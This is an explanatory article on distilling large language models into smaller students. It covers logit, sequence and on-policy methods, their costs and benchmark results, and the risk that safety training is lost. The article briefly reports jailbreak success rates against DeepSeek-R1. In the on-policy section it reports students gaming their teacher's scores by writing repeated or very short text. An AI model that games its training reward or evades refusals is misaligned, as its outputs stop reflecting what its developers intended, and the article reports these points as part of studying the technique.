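# Distilling large AI models into small ones, and what happens to safety when one open model has many descendants

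## What distillation is and how it differs from other ways of making a small model

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller, so it costs less to run, and it can come close to the teacher's results on the tasks its training covered. Developers use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own large models. They also distill models built by other companies, which they can do without access to the teacher's internals if they have a large enough collection of its answers.

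Distillation matters for AI safety because it can produce an incomplete copy of the original model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, warns that people who distil a model covertly may reproduce its main capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The brief is about distillation without permission, but a developer distilling its own model can lose the same safety measures, because permission has no effect on what the training copies. If the developer then publishes the student, models that other people build from it may lack those measures too.

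### What a language model does, and what training changes

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which BERT, a Google language model from 2018, predicts the blanked-out word after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful". BERT gave high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to many other words that would also fit, such as "future", "story" and "world". BERT fills in blanks anywhere in a sentence, whereas a chatbot only continues from the end, but both produce a probability for each possible token. To write a reply, the chatbot's software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

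The probabilities come from a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Nobody writes the rules by hand. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (here, the same as weights) and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model of this kind after its release.

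Training happens in stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives figures for these stages in the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built on the pretrained version of V3. During pretraining, the first stage, V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books, while the training software adjusted its weights to improve its predictions. A pretrained model has learned a great deal but only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights using a far smaller set of chosen examples, typically questions paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, which often follows, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

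Safety training uses these tools to make a model refuse harmful requests and otherwise act as the developer intends. For R1, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to tell the two apart, and used that model's scores as a reward. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as R1's mathematical ability. Developers therefore have no separate safety component to lock in place, and DeepSeek concedes that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its protections.

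Other safeguards are outside the weights, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get them. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9 percent of the time on its own and 4.3 percent of the time behind a separate screening system.

### Teacher and student

Distillation uses a large model, the teacher, as a source of examples for training a smaller one. It leaves the teacher's weights unchanged, whereas the more obvious way to shrink a model is to alter them. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave the method its name, suggests that researchers had been slow to adopt it because they identified a model's knowledge with its weights. The paper proposes treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs instead. A different network, with fewer weights in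 another arrangement, can then hold the same knowledge if it gives the same outputs.

Those outputs contain more than the teacher's top answer. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network classifying a picture of a BMW. It will hardly ever label the car a garbage truck, but it gives "garbage truck" a far higher probability than "carrot". These small probabilities show which things the teacher treats as similar, and a student trained to match them learns the same similarities.

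In one of their experiments, they trained a large teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a small student network to match the teacher's probabilities on examples that included no 3s. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors came from a single offset that made "3" too unlikely an answer, and when the researchers corrected it, the student got 98.6 percent of the threes right. (They chose the correction using test results, which inflates the 98.6 percent figure but not the 877.) The student had seen no 3s, so it must have learned about them from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. Its training examples alone would therefore have been a poor guide to what it had learned.

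People now use "distillation" more loosely. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates the technical meaning, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities, from the colloquial one, in which it trains on text that a stronger model has written. The technical kind is called logit distillation, after the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The colloquial kind, sequence distillation, needs only the finished text, which any paying customer of a chatbot can collect. The Manning edition of Lambert's book calls training on a stronger model's outputs the most common use of machine-written data, and reports that it has largely replaced human-written answers in teaching models to follow instructions.

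### Pruning, quantisation and ordinary fine-tuning

Several other techniques also turn one model into another, and two of them exist to save memory and computing time.

| Method | What it takes in | What it changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | A trained model | Removes some weights or sets them to zero | The same model with parts missing |
| Quantisation | A trained model | Stores each weight less precisely | The same model in a smaller file |
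| Ordinary fine-tuning | A trained model and a set of examples | Shifts the values of the weights | A model of the same size that behaves differently |
| Distillation | A teacher's outputs and a student network | Shifts the student's weights, leaving the teacher as it was | A second model |

Quantising a model with 7 billion weights from 32 bits per weight to 8 shrinks it from 28 gigabytes to 7. But there is a limit to how small quantisation can make a model. Even at one bit per weight, a model with 671 billion weights would need about 84 gigabytes, three times as much as the 7-billion-weight model at 32 bits. Distillation has no such limit because the developer chooses the student's size in advance, though the student may turn out too small to match its teacher.

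Developers can also combine these methods. DistilBERT, the student that Sanh and colleagues made from BERT, has 66 million weights, compared with BERT's 110 million. It kept 97 percent of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests and ran 60 percent faster. Their phone version took up 207 megabytes, and they noted that quantisation could shrink it further.

Distillation and ordinary fine-tuning are more alike than they appear in the table. As a procedure, sequence distillation is fine-tuning. The same software makes the same kind of adjustment using the same kind of question-and-answer pairs, and the only difference is that a teacher model wrote the answers. A developer can therefore leave the teacher out of the documentation and still accurately describe the result as a fine-tuned model.

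### Base model and teacher

A student's starting weights can be random, but then the developer has to pay for something like pretraining again, so most developers start from an existing model. This is the student's base model, and it doesn't have to be the teacher.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is one of six students that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with about 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuned it for two to three passes over some 800,000 examples. The student learned from DeepSeek's outputs, but its starting weights came from Qwen and DeepSeek copied none of R1's weights into it. It still solves 55.5 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1.

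Many researchers use the term "base model" only for a model that has had pretraining and nothing else. DeepSeek uses it more broadly in its list of student models, for whatever model each student started from. Its largest student started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. So a student can start with an earlier developer's fine-tuning in its weights, including any safety training, and distillation then trains it further on new examples.

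The training examples for R1-Distill came mostly from an intermediate version of R1, not the finished model. About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning problems, nearly all of them in mathematics and code. The intermediate version wrote the answers, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct and reasonably readable. The other 200,000 or so cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and come largely from material that DeepSeek had prepared for V3. The intermediate version had been through the first of R1's two main rounds of reinforcement learning but not the second, which DeepSeek designed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the student itself.

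### From model compression to Alpaca

The idea dates back to at least 2006, when Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil ran unlabelled data through an ensemble, a group of models that give a joint answer, and trained one small network on the scores. They called this model compression. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, recall that the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year as the Google paper, lists "mimicking models" and "compact approximations" among the other names in use, and credits Hinton and colleagues with "knowledge distillation". DistilBERT brought the method to general-purpose language models in 2019. Its makers, at the AI company Hugging Face, started the student from every second layer of BERT, so BERT was both the base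 model and the teacher. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on the language tests, and starting from random weights instead lowered the score by 3.69 points. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used a base model and a teacher from different companies. The Stanford group fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, for less than $600 in all.

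Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research for three reasons. Meta's licence for LLaMA, the base model, ruled out commercial use. OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs from text-davinci-003, the teacher, to develop competitors. The team also had not designed adequate safety measures. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89, though the test was small and the judges were five of the authors. Alpaca's answers were short, like its teacher's, but it seemed to make things up more often.

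Ba and Caruana point out that a student which mimics its teacher perfectly will make the same mistakes. Alpaca did not come close to perfect mimicry, and neither does any student trained on only a sample of what its teacher can do. Such a student will have some of the teacher's behaviors and lack others, and it may keep some from its base model that the teacher never had.

Developers don't always know which models theirs learned from, which makes it harder to tell which properties a student got from its teacher. DeepSeek trained the pretrained version of V3 on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding machine-written text. It found that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that its model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. R1 started from those weights, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned from R1, so it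 may also have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models without anyone intending it. Even a deliberately chosen teacher can be hard to trace. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, writes of "teacher ambiguity": the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can use one instead of the paid services of OpenAI or Anthropic.

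## How a student is trained to copy its teacher

A developer who picks an open-weight teacher over a paid service also gets a wider choice of training methods. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, and can run it on text that another model wrote. Logit distillation, unlike sequence distillation, needs those probabilities. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the training uses the probabilities the teacher gives to the student's tokens. In all three methods, the training software runs the student on some text and computes a number called the loss, which grows as the student gets further from its target. The software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to lower the loss.

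### Logit distillation

The softmax function turns the logits, the raw scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* with the subscript *i* is the logit of token *i*, *p* is the token's probability, and *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Dividing the logits by a higher temperature brings them closer together, which makes the probabilities more even.

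If a teacher model has only three possible next words for "The doctor told her to take two", with logits of 4 for "tablets", 2 for "pills" and 0 for "weeks", their probabilities at *T* = 1 are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At *T* = 2 they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, but the two less likely words now make up a third of the total probability.

An ordinary training text would contain just one of these words, most likely "tablets". The usual loss, cross-entropy, is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gives to "tablets". It ignores how the student divides the remaining probability between the other words. A student with logits of 4, 0 and 2 swaps "pills" and "weeks", but its cross-entropy is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, so the loss doesn't reveal the mistake. Drawing many words from the teacher would eventually reveal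 it, but "weeks" would appear only about once in 63 draws, and few sentences recur that often in a training set.

Logit distillation compares all the probabilities at once, using the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

*P* is the teacher's distribution, *Q* is the student's, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. The result is zero for a perfect copy and 0.20 for the student with the swapped words. Lowering this value teaches the student that "pills" is the natural substitute for "tablets" and that the sentence could also, with lower probability, be about two weeks off work.

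Developers often combine the two losses:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\,Q_1) + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T \parallel Q_T)$$

CE is the cross-entropy with *y*, the token that actually comes next in the text. The subscripts on *P* and *Q* give the temperature, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the correct answer than on the teacher's probabilities. They also wrote the second part as a cross-entropy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that this differs from the KL divergence only by a constant that the student cannot affect. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

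The factor of *T* squared makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The push on each of the student's logits is the gap between the student's probability and the teacher's, divided by *T*. The gap itself also shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*, since flatter distributions are closer together. For the student with the swapped words, the push on "pills" falls from 0.10 at *T* = 1 to 0.006 at *T* = 10. Multiplying by *T* squared, which is 100, raises it to 0.6, and increasing *T* further then changes it very little. A developer can therefore try different temperatures without the correct-answer part of the loss outweighing the teacher's part.

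Hinton and colleagues trained a large digit-recognising network that made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The large network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the small one apparently gained some of the benefit without seeing any shifted images. The comparison slightly favours distillation, because the 146-error network had no protection against memorising its training data. Some other form of protection might have closed part of the gap.

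The best temperature depended on the size of the student. Students with 300 or more units in each layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while those with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. A high temperature makes the student match even the teacher's lowest logits, which the teacher's training hardly constrains and which may be mostly noise. A very small student seems to do better when it is not trained to match them.

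Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared students and teachers from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. When they measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, very common tokens such as "the" and the comma contributed far more than their share. This pattern disappeared when they counted only the few most likely candidates at each position. The models therefore differed mostly in the probabilities they gave common tokens in places where neither was likely to use them. The researchers suspect that models keep a little probability on common tokens whatever the context, and that training a student to copy it is wasted effort.

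Using only the top candidates also saves memory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the teacher produces 100 million probabilities for a 1,000-token answer. Keeping the top 50 at each position reduces that to 50,000.

For logit distillation, a developer needs either the teacher's weights or a service that reports the teacher's probabilities. In its basic form, the method also requires both models to have the same vocabulary, since it compares them token by token. If the teacher treats "tablets" as one token and the student splits it into "tab" and "lets", their probabilities can't be compared directly.

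### Sequence distillation

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked on machine translation, where the quality of the whole sentence matters more than that of any one word. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so they replaced the whole distribution with the best single translation the teacher could find. A developer trains a teacher, has it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trains the student on those translations as if people had written them.

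In the English-to-German experiments, the teacher's chosen translation was a better training target than the word-by-word probabilities, even though it accounted for only 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability on average. The student had 84 million weights and the teacher 221 million. The table gives their scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. "Likeliest word" means that the model chose its most probable word at each step, and "beam search" means that it kept five partial translations at once.

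| Model | Likeliest word | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Student, word-by-word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student, teacher's sentences | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |

On a smaller Thai-to-English task the two kinds of distillation came out about level under beam search, so the advantage isn't universal.

Kim and Rush think the method works because the student no longer uses its limited capacity to model every acceptable translation. Their figures fit this explanation, since the student's own top translation accounted for 0.9 percent of its probability before distillation and 16.9 percent afterwards. The student translated better after distillation, but its perplexity on human translations, a measure of how badly a model predicts them, rose from 8.2 to 22.7. It had learned the teacher's top translations but little about the others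 the teacher could produce.

A developer can also filter the teacher's text before training the student on it. Kim and Rush took the teacher's 35 best candidates for each sentence and kept the one closest to the human translation. A further round of training on these sentences raised the student's beam-search score from 19.0 to 19.3. Similarly, DeepSeek discarded R1's wrong answers before training the R1-Distill models. Filtering gives the developer some control over what the student copies, because the student never sees the rejected text.

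Sequence distillation needs only the teacher's replies, so a developer can do it through a paid interface. The teacher and student can also have different vocabularies, because the student's software splits the replies into the student's own tokens. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) call training on replies alone black-box distillation, as opposed to white-box distillation, where the developer can see the teacher's probabilities.

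In theory, enough text from the teacher carries the same information as its probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, points out in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) that if a developer samples the teacher's replies at random, training on them has the same objective as training on its full distribution. But a real dataset has only one or a few replies per prompt, and filtering them or keeping only the best changes the distribution. The company also warns that a student can learn its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

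### The student's own mistakes

Both methods described so far train the student on text it did not write. In use, the student has to continue its own text, and it makes mistakes that its teacher would not. Suppose the student makes an error in the second line of a mathematics solution. Few of the teacher's solutions contain such an error, so the student has had little practice at noticing and correcting one. It may well make another error, which takes it further from anything it saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

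The damage can grow faster than the length of the answer. Song and Zheng give a worst-case result from imitation learning, in which machines learn by copying an expert. If the learner has a small chance ε of making a mistake at each step and never recovers, the total cost over *T* steps (here *T* is a length, not a temperature) can grow in proportion to ε times *T* squared. With one slip in every 10,000 tokens and no recovery, an average of about half a token comes after a slip in a 100-token answer, compared with about 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer. Real models sometimes recover, so these figures are upper limits.

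Gu and colleagues measured the effect in a small student with 125 million weights, made from OpenAI's GPT-2. With ordinary distillation, the extra error from this mismatch kept growing as the student wrote. Their own method trained the student on its own text, and the error was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens.

On-policy distillation takes its name from reinforcement learning, where "on-policy" means learning from one's own current behaviour. A typical version works as follows:

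1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer once, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student chose.
3. The software scores each token as the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The software adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
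5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −4.1. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning might give only one score for the whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen model, the student, treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. A much larger Qwen model, the teacher, gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the final wrong answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier text. The score measures how likely the teacher would be to write a token at that point, not whether the token is correct.

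*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presented generalised knowledge distillation, in which the developer chooses what share of the training text the student writes, from none to all, and a fixed dataset supplies the rest. The experiments used Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. Training entirely on the students' own text improved their scores 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. All the students had already had ordinary fine-tuning, because the teacher's feedback is useful only once a student can write passably.

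### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives low probability to outputs the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so it heavily penalizes a student that is likely to produce outputs the teacher gives low probability. The direction matters because a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly. If it could, both divergences would be zero.

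Suppose a teacher divides its probability almost evenly between two good answers, and its student is too small to do the same. Training could produce either of two imperfect students:

| | Good answer A | Good answer B | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

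Forward KL favours the broad student, which gives both good answers but gives a bad one 30 percent of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which is almost always right but hardly ever gives answer B.

Gu and colleagues chose reverse KL because, they argued, a small model can't represent everything a large one might write, and forward KL pushes it to give high probabilities to text the teacher would almost never produce. Agarwal and colleagues tried both directions and several compromises between them. Moving towards reverse KL often improved quality and made output less varied, but the best choice depended on the task.

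It is less clear how much variety a student loses. Gu and colleagues report almost no loss. In their test, 99.0 percent of four-word sequences in the student's answers were distinct, compared with 99.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But that test measures variety of wording, so it would not reveal whether the student had lost a whole type of answer. Gu and colleagues also argue that one correct answer is enough for many uses. A more recent paper, *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), finds that reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens badly. This could also affect whether the student picks up the teacher's rarer behaviours.

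The choice between forward and reverse KL can also change what access to the teacher a developer needs. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that when developers compare only the top few tokens, forward KL uses the teacher's most likely tokens and reverse KL uses the student's. A service that lists only its own top few tokens might therefore be enough for forward KL, but reverse KL needs a teacher that will report its probability for whatever tokens the student picks.

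Whether the student or the teacher writes the training text is a separate choice from the direction of the KL divergence, although researchers often change both together. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a student trained on its own text using reverse KL with one trained on the teacher's text using forward KL, so any difference between the two students could come from either change. The paper also shows that on-policy distillation no longer requires a shared vocabulary or a larger teacher. Its method matches the two models' tokens before comparing probabilities, which allowed a teacher with 1.7 billion weights to train a Llama model with 8 billion.

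### On-policy distillation in current models

By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a standard part of training at several companies. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. According to figures that Thinking Machines Lab quotes from the Qwen3 report, the method raised a student model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 55.0 to 74.4 percent. Reinforcement learning from a similar starting point reached 67.6 percent and took about ten times as much computing time.

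Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own test of the recipe. It first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on a larger reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60 percent on the same competition, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70 percent.

The first stage matters because on-policy distillation can only score what the student writes. If the student never produces a particular idea, the teacher can't reinforce it. Song and Zheng describe a related weakness. When the teacher penalizes a token, the training step raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. A token with a probability of 0.3 gets 300 times the boost of one at 0.001, even if the teacher rates the second much higher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text beforehand makes the student more likely to produce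 the missing tokens. Another remedy is to compare several candidates at each position instead of only the chosen one, but this uses more memory.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether a student can score well by writing bad text. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher gives the behaviour high probability. Yet some of the students that Gu and colleagues trained learned to write repeated phrases, or very short and meaningless strings, to which the teacher gave high probabilities. The difference is partly that Gu and colleagues added up scores over the rest of the answer, so a student could limit its penalty by stopping early, whereas Thinking Machines Lab scored each token separately. Gu and colleagues largely solved the problem by correcting for length and mixing some of the teacher's choices into the student's text. But the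 repeated phrases show that a teacher can give high probability to text that nobody would want.

Teachers can also give misleading scores to more sensible text. Zhan and colleagues had students write several answers to the same question and checked whether a wrong answer got a better distillation score than a right one. With a Qwen3 student of 1.7 billion weights, this happened on roughly 35 to 39 percent of mathematics prompts. On one set of graduate-level knowledge questions, the larger teacher did slightly worse: it happened on 60 percent of prompts with a teacher of 8 billion weights and on 66 percent with one of 32 billion.

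A teacher with better test scores does not always produce a better student. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to teach a smaller model from the same series, which has 1.5 billion weights, and saw little improvement. A version of the 7-billion-weight model that had been through further reinforcement learning was a much better teacher. They conclude that the original teacher helped little because it and the student had learned from the same data.

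They then reversed the experiment, using the original 1.5-billion-weight model to teach a version of it that reinforcement learning had already improved. The student fell back almost exactly to the original's level. It fell to about the same level when they used the 7-billion-weight model as the teacher, even though that model had scored slightly higher than the improved student. In both cases, on-policy distillation pulled the student towards its teacher's way of reasoning and erased its gains from reinforcement learning.

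Some evidence suggests that a teacher can also be too strong in logit distillation. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which a stronger teacher improved a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made it worse. Gu and colleagues found that students improved steadily with larger teachers, but their largest GPT-2 teacher had only 1.5 billion weights.

On-policy distillation is still weaker on long answers. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's scores became less reliable later in an answer, and that training became unstable at the later tokens first. By then the teacher is scoring a long passage unlike anything it would have generated, so the mismatch that on-policy distillation removes for the student partly returns for the teacher.

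| | Logit distillation | Sequence distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Teacher's probabilities, usually through its weights | Text alone | Teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote |
| Information per token | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or the top few tokens | One chosen token | One score, or scores for several candidates |
| Cost | One teacher pass over each text, and a lot of memory or storage | Teacher writes every answer, but developers can reuse the text | Student keeps writing and teacher keeps scoring throughout training |
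| Usual failure | Small student spreads probability onto poor answers or copies noise | Student goes astray after its own mistakes | Teacher misjudges unfamiliar or long text, and student's answers become less varied |

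## Why developers distil instead of training a small model directly

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* that it released the R1 students to give more people access to a powerful model while using less energy. These are reasons to want a small model, but whether distillation is the cheapest way to make one depends largely on whether the developer already has a teacher.

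### The cost of running a model

The saving from a small model depends on which cost matters to the person running it. Here is R1 beside a student with 7 billion weights:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 671 billion | 7 billion | 96 |
| Memory at 8 bits per weight | 671 gigabytes | 7 gigabytes | 96 |
| Weights used for each token | 37 billion | 7 billion | 5.3 |
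| Operations for each token | About 74 billion | About 14 billion | 5.3 |

The last row counts one multiplication and one addition for each weight used. It leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

The two ratios differ because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its designers divided most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small routing network picks a few experts for each token. The others stay in memory because the network may pick them for the next token. The student is a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

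Memory usually determines which model someone with a single machine can run. R1 at 8 bits per weight needs at least nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting working memory, while the student fits on a good laptop. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can process many requests together on one copy of R1, which spreads the cost of the memory across those users. Its saving from switching to the student may therefore be closer to fivefold than to 96-fold.

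Small models also respond faster on modest hardware. To write each token for one user, a computer has to read from memory every weight the model uses for that token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could therefore write at most about 14 tokens a second with the student, and fewer than 3 with R1 even if R1 fitted in its memory. Reasoning models take longer to answer because they write out long working first. At 14 tokens a second, a 10,000-token solution takes at least about 12 minutes.

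Some models are now small enough to run on a phone. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), on Google's current family of open-weight models, lists 0.8 gigabytes of memory for the smallest model after quantisation and 19.2 gigabytes for the largest. Google designed the two smallest sizes for phones and web browsers. A model on the user's own device works offline and doesn't need to send prompts to a company's servers.

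Over a model's lifetime, running it can easily cost more than training it. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running, so a model trained on 4 trillion tokens matches its training arithmetic after processing 12 trillion tokens in service. At 100 billion tokens a day, that takes four months. Developers therefore have good reason to spend more on training if that produces a smaller model that is just as capable.

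### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It took a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It then compared this model with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started from the same pretrained model but learned from the examples used to train the other R1 students.

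| Percentage correct | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model won on all four tests, by most on the hardest mathematics and on programming.

The reason may lie in how DeepSeek's reinforcement learning works. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and the training software compares each answer's score with the group's average. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will get all 16 wrong in about 85 percent of groups, while one that solves it 30 percent of the time will almost never do so. A small model therefore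 gains little from much of its practice on hard problems, but it can learn from every token of a teacher's worked solution. The practice also takes a lot of computation. DeepSeek had R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, write about 5.3 million answers during training.

The experiment does not show that 32 billion weights are too few for reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, says that Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size, scored 83.8 percent on AIME 2024 after a reinforcement learning stage with only 3,995 problems. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Qwen3-32B had better pretraining than the model DeepSeek used. Qwen3-32B was also trained on other models' output. Its pretraining text included material written by Qwen2.5 models, and before the reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned it on selected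 answers from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model.

The AIME 2024 scores that Thinking Machines Lab quotes for on-policy distillation come from a closer comparison by the Qwen team. The team took a model with 8 billion weights that it had already trained on teachers' answers, and continued training it in two separate runs, one with reinforcement learning and one with on-policy distillation. Both runs used only mathematics and code problems.

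| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.0 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the distillation cost about $3,600 and the reinforcement learning about $36,000.

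The team also argues that distillation gave the student new abilities, while reinforcement learning only made it more reliable at what it could already do. Its evidence is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, that share stayed at 90.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 percent on AIME 2025. After distillation, it rose to 93.3 percent and 86.7 percent. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each gain is one extra problem. The argument may be right, but this evidence for it is weak, and the evidence on cost and average scores is much stronger.

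### Distillation compared with ordinary pretraining

The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons both leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) includes it. The researchers, working mainly at Apple, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They trained the students to predict English web text from the teacher's probabilities alone, then compared them with models of the same size pretrained on text in the ordinary way.

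The researchers ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they kept a few teachers fixed and varied the students' size and amount of training. In the second, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. In the third, they paired ten teachers with students of five sizes. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) to within about 1 percent.

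According to the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, with diminishing returns. It also depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved through ordinary training. Teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students, even if one teacher is small and trained for a long time and the other is large and trained briefly.

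When a suitable teacher already exists, distillation gives a better student than ordinary pretraining for the same budget, but ordinary pretraining always catches up with enough data or computing power. A distilled student is limited by its teacher's errors, whereas a model trained directly on text is limited only by its own size and the data. Ordinary pretraining needs a larger budget to catch up when the student is larger, so distillation loses its advantage soonest for the smallest models.

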